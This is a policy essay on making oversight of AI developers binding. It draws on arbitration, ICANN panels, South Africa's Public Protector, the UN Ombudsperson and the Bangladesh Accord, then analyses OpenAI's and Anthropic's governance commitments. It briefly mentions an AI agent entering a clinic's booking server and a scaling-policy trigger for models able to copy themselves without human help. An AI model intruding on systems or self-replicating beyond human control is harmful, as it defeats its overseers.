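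Google or OpenAI could easily pay Maria. A start-up with eight employees and an agent built on another company's model might not survive a claim from all 4,000 of her patients, and even the largest developers couldn't pay for a catastrophe. Developers therefore need to cover such claims in advance, through insurance or a deposit that the panel can draw on.

### When somebody else carries out the ruling

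In disputes over internet addresses, a loser's refusal to comply is almost never a problem. Anyone who registers a .com address agrees to a disputes policy that ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, adopted in 1999. Suppose a fraudster registers an address one letter different from Maria's trademark and uses it to collect her patients' card numbers. For about $1,500, she can file a complaint with a body such as the World Intellectual Property Organization. She must show that the address is confusingly similar to her trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in it, and that he registered it and is using it in bad faith.

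The registrar, the company through which the fraudster registered the address, locks it soon after the complaint arrives so that he can't move it elsewhere. If Maria wins, the registrar waits ten business days and then transfers the address to her, unless he has shown that he is challenging the ruling in court. The transfer doesn't require his cooperation, and Maria may never learn his real name. The registrar has no stake in the dispute, but it could lose its accreditation from ICANN if it ignored rulings.

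This combines an interim measure with a default rule that favours the winner, which Meta's Oversight Board and Europe's appeals bodies both lack. A developer could copy it if its test network ran on another company's computers. The developer, the cloud company and the panel would sign a contract under which the cloud company disconnected the network after a ruling, unless a court stopped it within a fixed time. Developers that own their data centres would have to find another outsider able to disconnect the network.

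The method works best for simple, reversible actions. Transferring an address means changing an entry in a database, and if a court later disagrees, the registrar can change it back. No cloud company could carry out an order to improve a developer's safety culture, and wrongly disconnecting a service that hospitals depended on could do irreversible harm. The panel in a domain-name case can only cancel or transfer the address, so it can't award Maria damages for the stolen card numbers.

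### Money is easier to enforce than action

Nearly everything researchers know about obedience to awards concerns orders to pay money. Strain and colleagues found remedies other than money in only 19 of their 260 cases. The parties to an ICSID case must obey the whole award, but the ICSID treaty requires courts in other countries to enforce only the part that orders payment. Aron Broches, one of the treaty's main drafters, explained during the negotiations that a tribunal could order a party to do something, but courts could enforce only the damages for not doing it.

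That limit wouldn't apply to Maria, because ICSID takes only disputes that involve a government. Under ordinary American arbitration law, a court can confirm an award that orders a company to act, and can hold the company in contempt if it refuses. The greater difficulty is deciding whether it has refused. A payment of $40,000 is easy to verify, but if an arbitrator orders the developer to "isolate its test networks", the engineers might leave one connection open for software updates and sincerely believe they have complied. A judge is unlikely to punish them for disobeying an ambiguous order.

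The panel could write its orders to leave less room for argument. It could order that computers on the test network make no outgoing connections, that a named inspector check every month, and that the inspector's report settle whether the developer has complied. It could also attach a daily payment for non-compliance, if the contract allowed one, since courts are good at collecting money.

Delay is another problem, because an order to hold back a model is worthless once the model is released. Spain's creditors, by contrast, lose little if interest makes up for the years of waiting. Under ICSID's treaty, a tribunal's temporary orders don't count as awards, and courts abroad need not enforce them. American courts have enforced some temporary orders by arbitrators in commercial cases. A developer that was serious about binding itself could agree in its contract that the panel's temporary orders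 take effect immediately and that it won't oppose a request for a court to confirm them.

### Why do losers pay?

A company or government might pay an arbitration award because it expects a court to take the money anyway, or because people would stop trusting it if it didn't. Brewster (2013) sets out the reasoning behind the second explanation, which is that when a tribunal publicly confirms that a state broke its word, others become less willing to sign treaties with it. If reputation is the main reason awards are paid, a panel reviewing AI developers that can only publish its findings might achieve nearly as much as one backed by courts.

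A rough example shows how enforcement and reputation together affect whether a company should pay. Suppose a company owes $10 million, resisting would cost it $1 million in legal fees, and interest cancels out any gain from delay. If the winner has a 95% chance of eventually collecting, resisting costs the company $10.5 million on average, so it should pay even if it doesn't care about its reputation. If the chance is 50%, resisting costs $6 million on average, and the company should pay only if refusing would do more than $4 million of damage to its reputation.

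Only eight of the 151 winners in ICSID's figures collected damages by seizing property, which could mean that seizure hardly matters or that the threat of it is usually enough. Argentina's case suggests that other pressures can matter more than courts. *Compliance with ISDS Awards* (Chernykh, Langford and colleagues, 2022) summarises a study of five awards that Argentina first resisted and later partly paid. Court enforcement played only a minimal role in the decision to pay. Argentina wanted loans from development banks and access to bond markets, and the US government had suspended Argentina's trade preferences over the unpaid awards. That suspension was a punishment by the creditors' own government, not really damage to Argentina's reputation.

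Domestic politics may affect when governments pay awards. Four in five of the countries that paid between 2021 and 2025 had held a national election in the previous year, according to a report covered in City AM's *Governments owe $80bn in investor-state Arbitration losses*. By chance, a country that votes every four years would have held one in the previous year about a quarter of the time. A newly elected government can perhaps blame the bill on its predecessor, and it has years before the next election.

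Unpaid awards against Spain could help show whether the threat of seizure makes states pay. American courts have confirmed some of these awards but not others, and investors holding confirmed awards are closer to seizing Spanish property in the United States. Spain's reputation and its argument about EU law are much the same for both groups. If Spain had paid most of the confirmed awards and few of the others by 2029, the threat of seizure would be the likely reason. Researchers would have to allow for the possibility that investors with larger or stronger claims went to the American courts first.

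Companies resemble AI developers more than Spain does, and an experiment could test why they pay awards. Rogers and colleagues suggest that contracts should charge interest after an award and make the loser pay the winner's costs of collecting it. Both terms make it more expensive to resist paying, without changing the effect on the loser's reputation. An arbitration institution could ask companies to let it assign the terms at random, then ask both sides a year after each award how much the loser had paid, when, and whether anyone had threatened to go to court. With 200 awards in each group, a rise from 74% to 84% in the share paid without a court filing would be unlikely to occur by chance. If the terms made no difference, concern for reputation or a wish to keep doing business with the winner would explain why losers pay better than the expense of resisting would.

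## What changed when advisory review became binding

Four review bodies that could once only advise have gained the power to bind: the panels that review ICANN's decisions on internet names, South Africa's Public Protector, the UN Ombudsperson who reviews names on a terrorism sanctions list, and a factory-safety programme in Bangladesh. Arbitration can't show the effect of such a change, because its awards bind the loser from the start. After the change, people got remedies in South Africa, at the UN and in Bangladesh that advice had failed to get them. ICANN's panels gained much less, because they can make a binding finding that ICANN broke its rules but can only recommend what it should do next.

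### ICANN: a binding finding and an optional remedy

ICANN decides which endings, such as .com and .org, internet addresses can have and which company runs each one. Anyone harmed by one of ICANN's decisions can ask a panel of arbitrators whether ICANN broke its own bylaws.

ICM Registry, which wanted to run the .xxx domain for pornographic sites, won the first ruling in February 2010. ICANN's board had let it begin contract talks in 2005 but rejected it in 2007, after several governments had objected. The panel found for ICM by two votes to one, but held that its ruling was only advisory. It based this on the wording of the bylaws, according to the copy of the ruling that ICANN (2016) later filed in another case. A panel could "declare" that ICANN had broken its rules and "recommend" a pause, but the board only had to "consider" the ruling. The case took two years and cost ICM $3.5 million,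 according to The Register (2010).

ICANN's board followed the panel's ruling even though it was advisory. In June 2010 the board accepted two of the panel's main findings, while recording that it had not decided whether it agreed with them (ICANN, 2010). It approved ICM's contract in March 2011, 13 months after the ruling.

The next panel to consider the question held in August 2014 that its rulings bound both sides. ICANN's bylaws had changed since 2010 to call rulings "final", but a panel could still only "declare" and "recommend". The case began after DotConnectAfrica Trust applied to run .africa and ICANN's board rejected it in 2013 on the advice of a committee of governments. By the trust's account, ICANN then signed a contract with the trust's competitor one day after the trust asked it to wait for the panel. In May 2014 the panel told ICANN to stop processing applications for .africa.

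ICDR's *Final Declaration* (2015) gives the panel's reasons. ICANN had adopted arbitration rules under which awards are normally binding. It had also made every applicant give up the right to sue, so an applicant who won a ruling that ICANN could ignore would have had no other remedy. The panel thought ICANN should at least have warned people that they might pay for an expensive case, win it and get nothing.

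In July 2015 the panel found that the board should have investigated before following the governments' advice. It recommended that ICANN resume evaluating the trust's application, and the board ordered this a week later, according to Domain Mondo (2015). But as the trade publication BTW Media points out, the trust had won only the right to continue with its application. It couldn't show enough support from African governments, and .africa went to its competitor.

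By then the US government had announced, in March 2014, that it would give up its oversight of the internet's naming system, according to ICANN. ICANN wanted this to happen, and its critics could help to block it. The plan's section on names was conditional on reforms to ICANN's accountability (ICG's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal*). The board resisted some of these reforms. Its chairman opposed two proposals to give outside groups legal powers over the board, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Must Reject the ICANN Transition If Accountability Falls Short*, which argued for keeping American oversight if the reforms were too weak.

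Under the bylaws ICANN adopted on 27 May 2016 (ICANN, 2016), a panel's ruling is final and binding as far as the law allows. If the board rejects it, the claimant can ask a court to enforce it, and the court doesn't reconsider the facts. *Annex 01* (CCWG-Accountability, 2016) proposed that any change to these rules should also need the consent of a body representing ICANN's community, so the board can't weaken them alone. But the panels' powers over remedies hardly grew. They can declare a breach, yet can still only recommend that ICANN suspend a decision.

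In 2016 a little-known company, Nu Dot Co, won the right to run .web at auction for $135 million, with money from Verisign, which runs .com. The runner-up, Afilias, complained that this secret arrangement broke the auction rules. In 2021 a panel found that ICANN had violated its bylaws by moving towards a contract without deciding whether the arrangement broke the rules. Afilias asked the panel to disqualify Nu Dot Co, but the panel said ICANN should first decide whether to do so.

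In *Consideration of Final Declaration in the Afilias Domains No. 3 Limited* (2022), ICANN's board ordered payment of the $929,000 in costs that the panel had awarded Afilias. It called the rest of the ruling a "non-binding recommendation" and sent it to a committee. According to Domain Incite, ICANN took 16 months after the ruling became final to decide that Nu Dot Co had broken no rules.

Afilias's successor, Altanovo, started a second case in July 2023. Panels are supposed to aim for a ruling within six months, but BTW Media reports that the main hearing in this case took place in November 2025 and that the case was still open the following June. A month later, Verisign had control of .web (Domain Name Wire, 2026). Verisign said the parties had resolved their disputes on confidential terms. In *web could be a huge payday for Verisign*, Murphy (2026) infers that Verisign paid Altanovo to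 drop the case. After ten years, apparently no panel had decided whether the arrangement broke the auction rules.

Namecheap, which sells internet addresses, did go to court after winning its case. It had challenged the removal of price caps on .org and .info, and in 2022 a panel found that ICANN's staff had removed the caps without the formal board decision they needed. The panel recommended that the board study the question and, if it thought caps were in the public interest, try to negotiate their return. The board hired an economist and decided in November 2024 not to restore the caps. A California court confirmed the panel's ruling as a judgment but refused to make ICANN negotiate, because ICANN had considered the recommendations and there was "nothing for this Court to enforce" (Murphy (2025), in *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps*).

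Namecheap may not have lost much by this. The price of .info rose from $10.84 in 2019 to $19 in 2025, but the old formula, as BTW Media describes it, would have allowed a price of about $25.60 by then. The price of .org didn't rise.

ICANN did what the winner wanted after the advisory ruling of 2010, but mostly didn't after the binding rulings of 2021 and 2022. The 2010 case was easier, because ICM had no rival for .xxx and ICANN had no signed contract to undo. Still, a similar rule would do little for Maria, because the developer would have to accept that it had broken its own rule on isolating tests but could refer the question of disconnecting the network to a committee.

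### South Africa: officials must obey or go to court

South Africa's Public Protector investigates misconduct in government. The 1996 constitution lets her or him "take appropriate remedial action", but for almost twenty years it was unclear whether anyone had to comply. In 2014 a High Court judge held that the government could reject the Public Protector's findings if it had rational reasons, which is close to a duty to comply or explain.

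That March the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, had reported on President Jacob Zuma's private home at Nkandla. The state had spent more than 200 million rand on it in the name of security. Madonsela found that some of the work had nothing to do with security, including a swimming pool, an amphitheatre, a cattle enclosure and a chicken run. She told Zuma to repay a reasonable part of the cost, but he didn't. His police minister produced a report that cleared him, in which he said the pool was a source of water for fighting fires, and the National Assembly endorsed the report.

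Two opposition parties took the matter to the Constitutional Court, which ruled unanimously against Zuma and the Assembly on 31 March 2016. It held that remedial action is binding unless a court sets it aside. Zuma could have asked a court to do that, but he couldn't simply adopt his minister's conclusions instead. The judges added that the effect depends on what the Public Protector orders, so a report that only makes suggestions creates no duty to follow them. They gave the Treasury 60 days to calculate how much Zuma owed. He paid 7.8 million rand that September, less than 4% of what the state had spent.

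The judgment made it unlawful for a president to do nothing. Until then, a president could fail to act, and somebody else had to find a way to make him comply.

Madonsela's last report, in 2016, was a more important test of this. It dealt with allegations that the Gupta family, who were friends of Zuma's, had improperly influenced his government. Madonsela ordered him to appoint a commission of inquiry under a judge chosen by the chief justice, so that Zuma would not choose his own investigator. He asked the High Court to set the order aside and lost in December 2017. A month later he appointed the commission, which heard years of public evidence about corruption under his presidency.

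Binding power also made bad decisions more dangerous. In 2017 Madonsela's successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, ordered a parliamentary committee to begin amending the constitution to change the central bank's mandate. The bank went to court, and a judge set the order aside within two months. In 2019 the Constitutional Court upheld a ruling that Mkhwebane must personally pay 15% of the bank's legal costs, and Parliament removed her from office in 2023. A panel that could order an AI developer to withdraw a model would need similar court review, with challenges heard within days.

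### The UN Ombudsperson: a recommendation that takes effect by itself

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations that it associates with ISIL (Islamic State) or Al-Qaida. Governments must freeze their assets and stop the listed people from travelling. A committee of all 15 Council members manages the list by consensus, so until 2011 any member could keep a name on it indefinitely. In 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal, but at first the Ombudsperson could only give the committee information and observations.

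European judges forced a change, because the sanctions would be much weaker if European governments couldn't lawfully freeze the assets of people on the list. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because nobody had shown him the evidence against him. In September 2010 a lower EU court ruled for him again. It said the new Ombudsperson was no substitute for a court, because every committee member still had to agree to remove someone from the list.

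The Security Council rewrote the rule in June 2011, in Resolution 1989. It now works as follows:

1. A person on the list petitions the Ombudsperson, who spends several months collecting information from governments and questioning the petitioner.
2. The Ombudsperson recommends keeping or removing the name. If the recommendation is to keep it, the name stays unless the committee agrees to remove it.
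3. If the recommendation is to remove it, the committee discusses the report, and a 60-day period begins when the discussion ends.
4. The name stays if all 15 members agree, within those 60 days, to keep it.
5. If they don't all agree, any member can have the question sent to the Security Council, which gets another 60 days. The sanctions continue in the meantime.
6. The sanctions end if no member does this, or if the Council doesn't vote to keep the name.

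Suppose the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, and one government objects while the other 14 have no strong view. The name would have stayed on the list under the old rule. Now the objector can delay removal by sending the question to the Council, but would need eight other members to vote to keep the name, with no permanent member vetoing. A veto would block the decision to keep the name, and so would help the person seeking removal.

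In the rule's first decade, the committee never voted to override a recommended removal, and no member sent one to the Council. About 60 people and 28 organisations came off the list through the Ombudsperson, roughly three-quarters of those whose cases were decided. Kadi was removed in October 2012. Some governments must have disliked some of these recommendations, but blocking one would have meant persuading eight others in a formal vote.

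Default rules don't always have this effect, since platforms can ignore Appeals Centre Europe's default decisions. At the UN, the legal duty to freeze the person's assets ends without the committee having to act. A developer could get closer to this by writing its panel's powers as conditions on permissions. Its rules might allow engineers to run a test network only while the panel had no outstanding objection. If the panel objected, the permission would end after three days unless every director voted to keep it, so a single director could stop the board from overriding the panel. Someone would still have to disconnect the network, but an engineer who kept it running would be breaking the company's rules.

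The rule applies only once the Ombudsperson has made a recommendation, so petitioners had to wait when the post was vacant for almost a year from August 2017. People who are removed from the list also get no compensation for the years when their assets were frozen. People on the UN's other sanctions lists have no Ombudsperson, which suggests that the Council gave up only as much control as the European judges forced it to.

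### Bangladesh: a contract that unions could enforce

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors working for clothing brands had visited at least two of the factories inside. Those audits were voluntary and mainly covered working conditions rather than the building's strength. The brands kept the reports private, and nobody had a duty to fix the problems an auditor found.

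Unions had proposed an enforceable agreement before the disaster. It needed four companies to take effect, but by late 2012 only PVH, which owns Tommy Hilfiger, and the German retailer Tchibo had signed. Within a month of the collapse, about 40 companies had signed a new version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, and more than 200 eventually did.

The Accord hired its own engineers, who inspected about 1,600 factories and published what they found. The brands promised two global union federations that they would require their suppliers to make the necessary repairs, help make them affordable, and stop buying from any factory that refused. A committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives heard disputes. Either side could then go to arbitration and have a court in the brand's home country enforce the award.

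The factories didn't sign the Accord, so an owner who ignored the engineers broke no contract with the unions but could lose every customer who had signed it. Governments and large companies that buy AI services could make a similar agreement with a review body, without needing developers' consent, and promise to stop buying from any developer that left a serious fault unrepaired. But Bangladesh had thousands of garment factories, while AI has only a handful of leading developers. If all of them had the same fault, the buyers would have no one else to buy from.

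By the time the first Accord expired in May 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards that engineers found in their first inspections. The figure later passed 90%. Many repairs were years late, and only a minority of factories had finished all of theirs by 2018.

Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies did not sign. Gap had said it would sign if the unions changed the terms on resolving disputes in court, so it evidently saw the arbitration clause as a risk. These companies set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Alliance also inspected factories and dropped those that refused to make repairs, but no union could take it to arbitration. When it closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of repairs.

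The non-binding programme did at least as well on those figures. But each programme counted its own repairs by its own method, and the Alliance covered fewer than half as many factories. Many factories also supplied companies in both programmes, so pressure from the Accord probably helped the Alliance's record. In 2016 four labour-rights groups checked the Accord's published inspections of 175 shared factories that the Alliance had described as on track, and found that about six in ten still lacked adequate fire exits. The four groups had helped to create the Accord, though, and many of the factories may have fixed their exits later. The repair rates alone don't show that the binding contract made factories safer than the Alliance did.

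The arbitrations are better evidence that the contract had some force. In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands, whose names remain confidential, for failing to make suppliers meet repair deadlines and failing to help them pay for the repairs. The brands argued that the arbitrators couldn't hear the claims yet, but lost that argument in September 2017, and both had settled by the following January. One agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, plus $300,000 to a union fund for workers. The repair money came to only about $13,000 per factory, and the workers had waited more than a year for it. But the company had resisted paying, and the old audits had no way to make a brand pay for repairs.

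### What made the powerful party give way

| | Old rule | What changed it | New rule | What gives a ruling force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN's panels | The board considers the ruling | The US government's conditions for giving up oversight | The finding binds; most remedies are recommendations | A court, but only for what the panel decided |
| Public Protector | Unclear; officials could perhaps refuse with reasons | A Constitutional Court judgment | Officials must comply unless a court sets the order aside | A court |
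| UN Ombudsperson | One state could block removal | European court rulings | Removal happens unless states act together to stop it | A default rule |
| Bangladesh Accord | Brands could ignore audits | A disaster and a union campaign | Brands must get the repairs made | A contract for the brands; loss of orders for the factories |

Zuma had no say in the change, because judges were interpreting a constitution that already bound him. The other three gave way because each needed something that others could withhold. ICANN needed the US government's approval to become independent, the Security Council needed European governments to apply its sanctions, and the clothing brands needed customers who had just seen pictures of a collapsed factory.

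AI developers are in a position most like ICANN's. They want Congress to replace differing state laws with one federal law, and Congress could require them to accept binding review in exchange. The US government used its bargaining power over ICANN before giving up its oversight, and had much less afterwards. If Congress overrode the state laws first and left review for later, it would lose much of its bargaining power over AI developers before using it. None of the three bills now before Congress makes binding review a condition of overriding state laws.

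A court could also rule that promises developers have already made are binding, as the South African judges did with three words in the constitution. Under California's SB 53, judges can interpret a developer's safety framework, and OpenAI's agreements with state attorneys general could give them more to interpret. But a developer can rewrite its framework on its own, which a South African president can't do with the constitution.

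No AI incident has yet had the effect of Rana Plaza. The firmest result of the hacking incidents of summer 2026 was the White House pact. The incidents embarrassed the companies, but the victims were mostly other businesses, and no union or consumer group had a contract ready for developers to sign. The clothing brands could sign quickly partly because the unions had written most of the agreement a year earlier. Advocates of binding AI review should probably finish drafting an agreement before a disaster happens.

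How much a party loses by giving way may matter even more. The Security Council's members lose almost nothing by taking a few dozen people off a sanctions list. Zuma's debt was about half a million dollars, and the larger known settlement in Bangladesh was $2.3 million. A developer that had to hold back a major model for three months might lose hundreds of times as much, so it would need far more pressure to agree.

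### Four successes out of how many?

This section includes these four cases because their reviewers gained binding power, so the cases can't show how often advisory review becomes binding. Their histories would be the same whether they were four successes among 40 advisory bodies that faced similar pressure, a rate of 10%, or four among five, a rate of 80%.

In many cases, advisory review has not become binding. Campaigners have sought binding powers for the development banks' grievance panels for years, but in June IFC's Board instead removed microfinance from its panel's remit. Parliament did not make the ombudsman's recommendations binding after British women were refused compensation for pension failings. In Bangladesh, the unions' first agreement failed, though it had much the same aims as the one that succeeded a year later.

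The cases also don't show how much of the later improvement came from binding force. Each reviewer gained power when publicity was at its height, and some organisations would have behaved better for a while anyway. This doubt is weakest in the UN case, because the committee's members, the list and the Ombudsperson stayed much the same while the voting rule changed. A researcher could compare how often petitions with similar evidence led to removal under the old and new rules, but the evidence is secret and few petitions were decided under the old rule.

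A fairer study would start with every ombudsman, grievance panel and inspection scheme that asked for binding powers after, say, 1990, and record which ones got them. It would then compare what complainants received in the five years before and after each request, successful or not. If complainants did just as well where the request failed, then pressure for binding powers, rather than the powers themselves, probably caused most of the improvement.

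## Whether AI developers can withdraw from constraints they accepted

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted limits on what their managers can do, and each has already escaped one. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive in 2023, but he soon returned and most of the directors left. Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, then dropped the promise in 2026. Withdrawing would now be harder for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because two state attorneys general could take OpenAI to court. The public has not seen overseers at either company stop something that managers were determined to do.

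### OpenAI's board in 2023

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't make the decision last, because OpenAI needed the employees and investors who wanted him back. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about safety, according to Stokel-Walker, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. A board that halted a release might keep the support of staff, particularly if some of them had asked for the halt. It would probably find it harder to keep the support of investors.

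A board also needs to know when to act. Caputo pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI's directors relied on a Safety Advisory Group for warnings, and that the chief executive appointed the group's members, who rotated every year. If researchers reported a danger and the group disagreed, it could recommend doing nothing. By then, almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the board changed.

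### What the attorneys general got in writing

In October 2025 OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation but controls it through a special class of shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object to the restructuring if OpenAI met certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives that state's conditions in full.

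The nonprofit can appoint and remove the corporation's directors as long as it holds the special shares, and the nonprofit's board decides whether to give those up. The corporation also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create most kinds of new shares that could carry votes for directors.

OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract with the corporation must give it an "effective approval right" over safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. If it doesn't intervene, Sam Altman or someone designated in his place decides whether a model is safe enough. The corporation's directors may consider only its mission on safety questions, so a stockholder would struggle to sue them for giving up profit.

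It's less clear whether the committee's power can be reduced. OpenAI agreed that the committee "will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, but also agreed to notify the attorney general of any "material changes" to that authority. The promise to give notice would be unnecessary if no change were possible. A judge might have to decide whether the nonprofit's board could weaken the committee just by giving notice.

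The agreement requires OpenAI's nonprofit to notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to the largest changes, such as giving up control of the corporation or rewriting its mission. The 21 days begin only when the notice is complete, and the nonprofit pays for experts to help review the proposal. The attorney general has no explicit veto, but either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI can't cancel it alone, as it could one of its own policies.

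According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". That presumably includes Maria, whose booking server an AI agent entered. But she isn't a party to either state's conditions, so she would have to persuade an elected attorney general to act. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court. They may hesitate to fight such a large employer, and the first condition in California's agreement is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state.

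Many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the corporation's board, so if the nonprofit overruled the corporation, they would partly be overruling themselves. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker it would be hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The attorneys general required the nonprofit to have at least two directors who are not on the corporation's board within a year. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the nonprofit's board. So does the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and observes the corporation's board meetings without a vote.

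The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Kolter later testified that his committee had delayed releases, which partly answers the criticism, but outsiders don't know how long the delays were or whether managers objected. If the delays were short and managers agreed to them, the committee used its power but didn't show that it could win a dispute.

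### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator in October, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one share that carries no right to profits but lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another share with no right to profits, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors.

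The trust has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The founders helped choose the first trustees. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four current trustees, including former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the head of a national security think tank. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

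The trustees can't block a model directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that under the filing they have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, and the model might be released before they succeeded. The trust's board majority also depends on keeping its seats filled. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break most ties.

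The extent of shareholders' power to override the trust has been hard to determine. The trust's designers allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change it without the trustees' consent, and made the required supermajority grow as the trust gained power (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not tell whether the trust could act against stockholders' wishes, because Anthropic had not published the details. In October, loops found no override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. The certificate required the trust's consent to convert its share into an ordinary one, so any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

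The October filing made the position somewhat clearer, and Mowshowitz reads it as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees will hold a separate class of shares that votes only on certain limited matters. The trust is therefore much better protected against outside investors, who can hardly affect any vote, than against the people whose decisions it is supposed to check.

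The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their company for 90 days. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any takeover of the board (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to another holder or ceasing to exist. Directors would still have to follow the company's public purpose.

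Going public made it easier for the trust's supporters to sue the company's directors. Under Delaware law, stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose if together they own at least $2 million of its shares. Before the listing, they would have needed 2% of the company. Such a suit would still be difficult to win because courts seldom second-guess directors.

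### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company had "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that commitment.

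Anthropic now publishes what it thinks the whole industry should do, but says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the risk to society depends on all developers. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies carried on, it said, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

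Anthropic replaced the old commitment mostly with promises to report. It publishes safety goals that are "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress toward them. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks of its models. The chief executive and a designated employee, the responsible scaling officer, decide whether the risks are acceptable. The board and the trust must both approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

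The same two people propose changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust, but the trustees don't have to agree. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. California's SB 53 can make a developer's published safety framework enforceable, but Anthropic addresses that law's requirements in a separate document, so breaking a promise in the policy wouldn't necessarily break the law.

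In an April amendment, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which preserved its discretion but created no duty to pause. Another amendment later that month increased oversight by letting the trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Anthropic can reply that the policy always allowed for amendment. But people who had taken the commitment to pause seriously would have expected it to bind the company under competitive pressure, which is the reason Anthropic gave for the change.

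Anthropic took the same position in its October share filing. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved self-improving AI, and that it would not slow down alone.

### Who could stop a withdrawal

| Constraint | Who holds the power | Who can remove them | Who can change the rule | Who can sue | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI nonprofit's control of the business | The nonprofit's directors | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board, after notice to the attorneys general | The attorneys general | Dismissal of Altman in 2023, soon reversed |
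| OpenAI's safety committee | Directors of the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | Disputable; the attorney general must get notice | The attorneys general | Delays to releases, according to its chair |
| Anthropic's trust | Up to five trustees | Unclear; they elect their own successors | Founders and employees together, by Mowshowitz's reading | Stockholders, over directors' duties; otherwise unclear | Appointment of directors |
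| Anthropic's scaling policy | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The board | The board, after consulting the trust | Nobody under the policy itself | No publicly known pause |

Earlier ethics boards had even less protection. Google dissolved its advisory council in 2019 and Axon bypassed its ethics board in 2022, and neither company had to amend a rule or ask anyone's permission. OpenAI's agreement with California improves on this because someone outside the company can object before a change takes effect and ask a judge to intervene.

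### Keeping promises revocable

Developers write safety rules for models that don't exist yet, so some of the rules will be wrong. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required stricter safeguards once a model showed certain signs of being able to survive and copy itself without human help. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first specified, didn't need those safeguards, and made it a trigger for more testing instead. It also doubled the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic judged its own rules in both cases, but neither change looks like an obvious evasion. A company bound to the original rules would have spent effort on the wrong precautions.

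The other argument for letting developers withdraw from constraints is that a developer that pauses alone may lose ground to a careless rival without making the world any safer. An Anthropic board member defended the more flexible policy as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Members of Meta's Oversight Board use the same image, from the story of Odysseus, to recommend that companies bind themselves, but the analogy doesn't account for competition.

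Entrenchment means making a commitment hard for the party that made it to amend or revoke. The case for it is that a promise matters most when keeping it is a burden, which is also when managers are most likely to conclude that the promise was a mistake. They may be sincere, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they are correcting an error or making an excuse. A revocable promise is also a poor reason for legislators to hold off on a law, or for a safety researcher to take a job with the developer.

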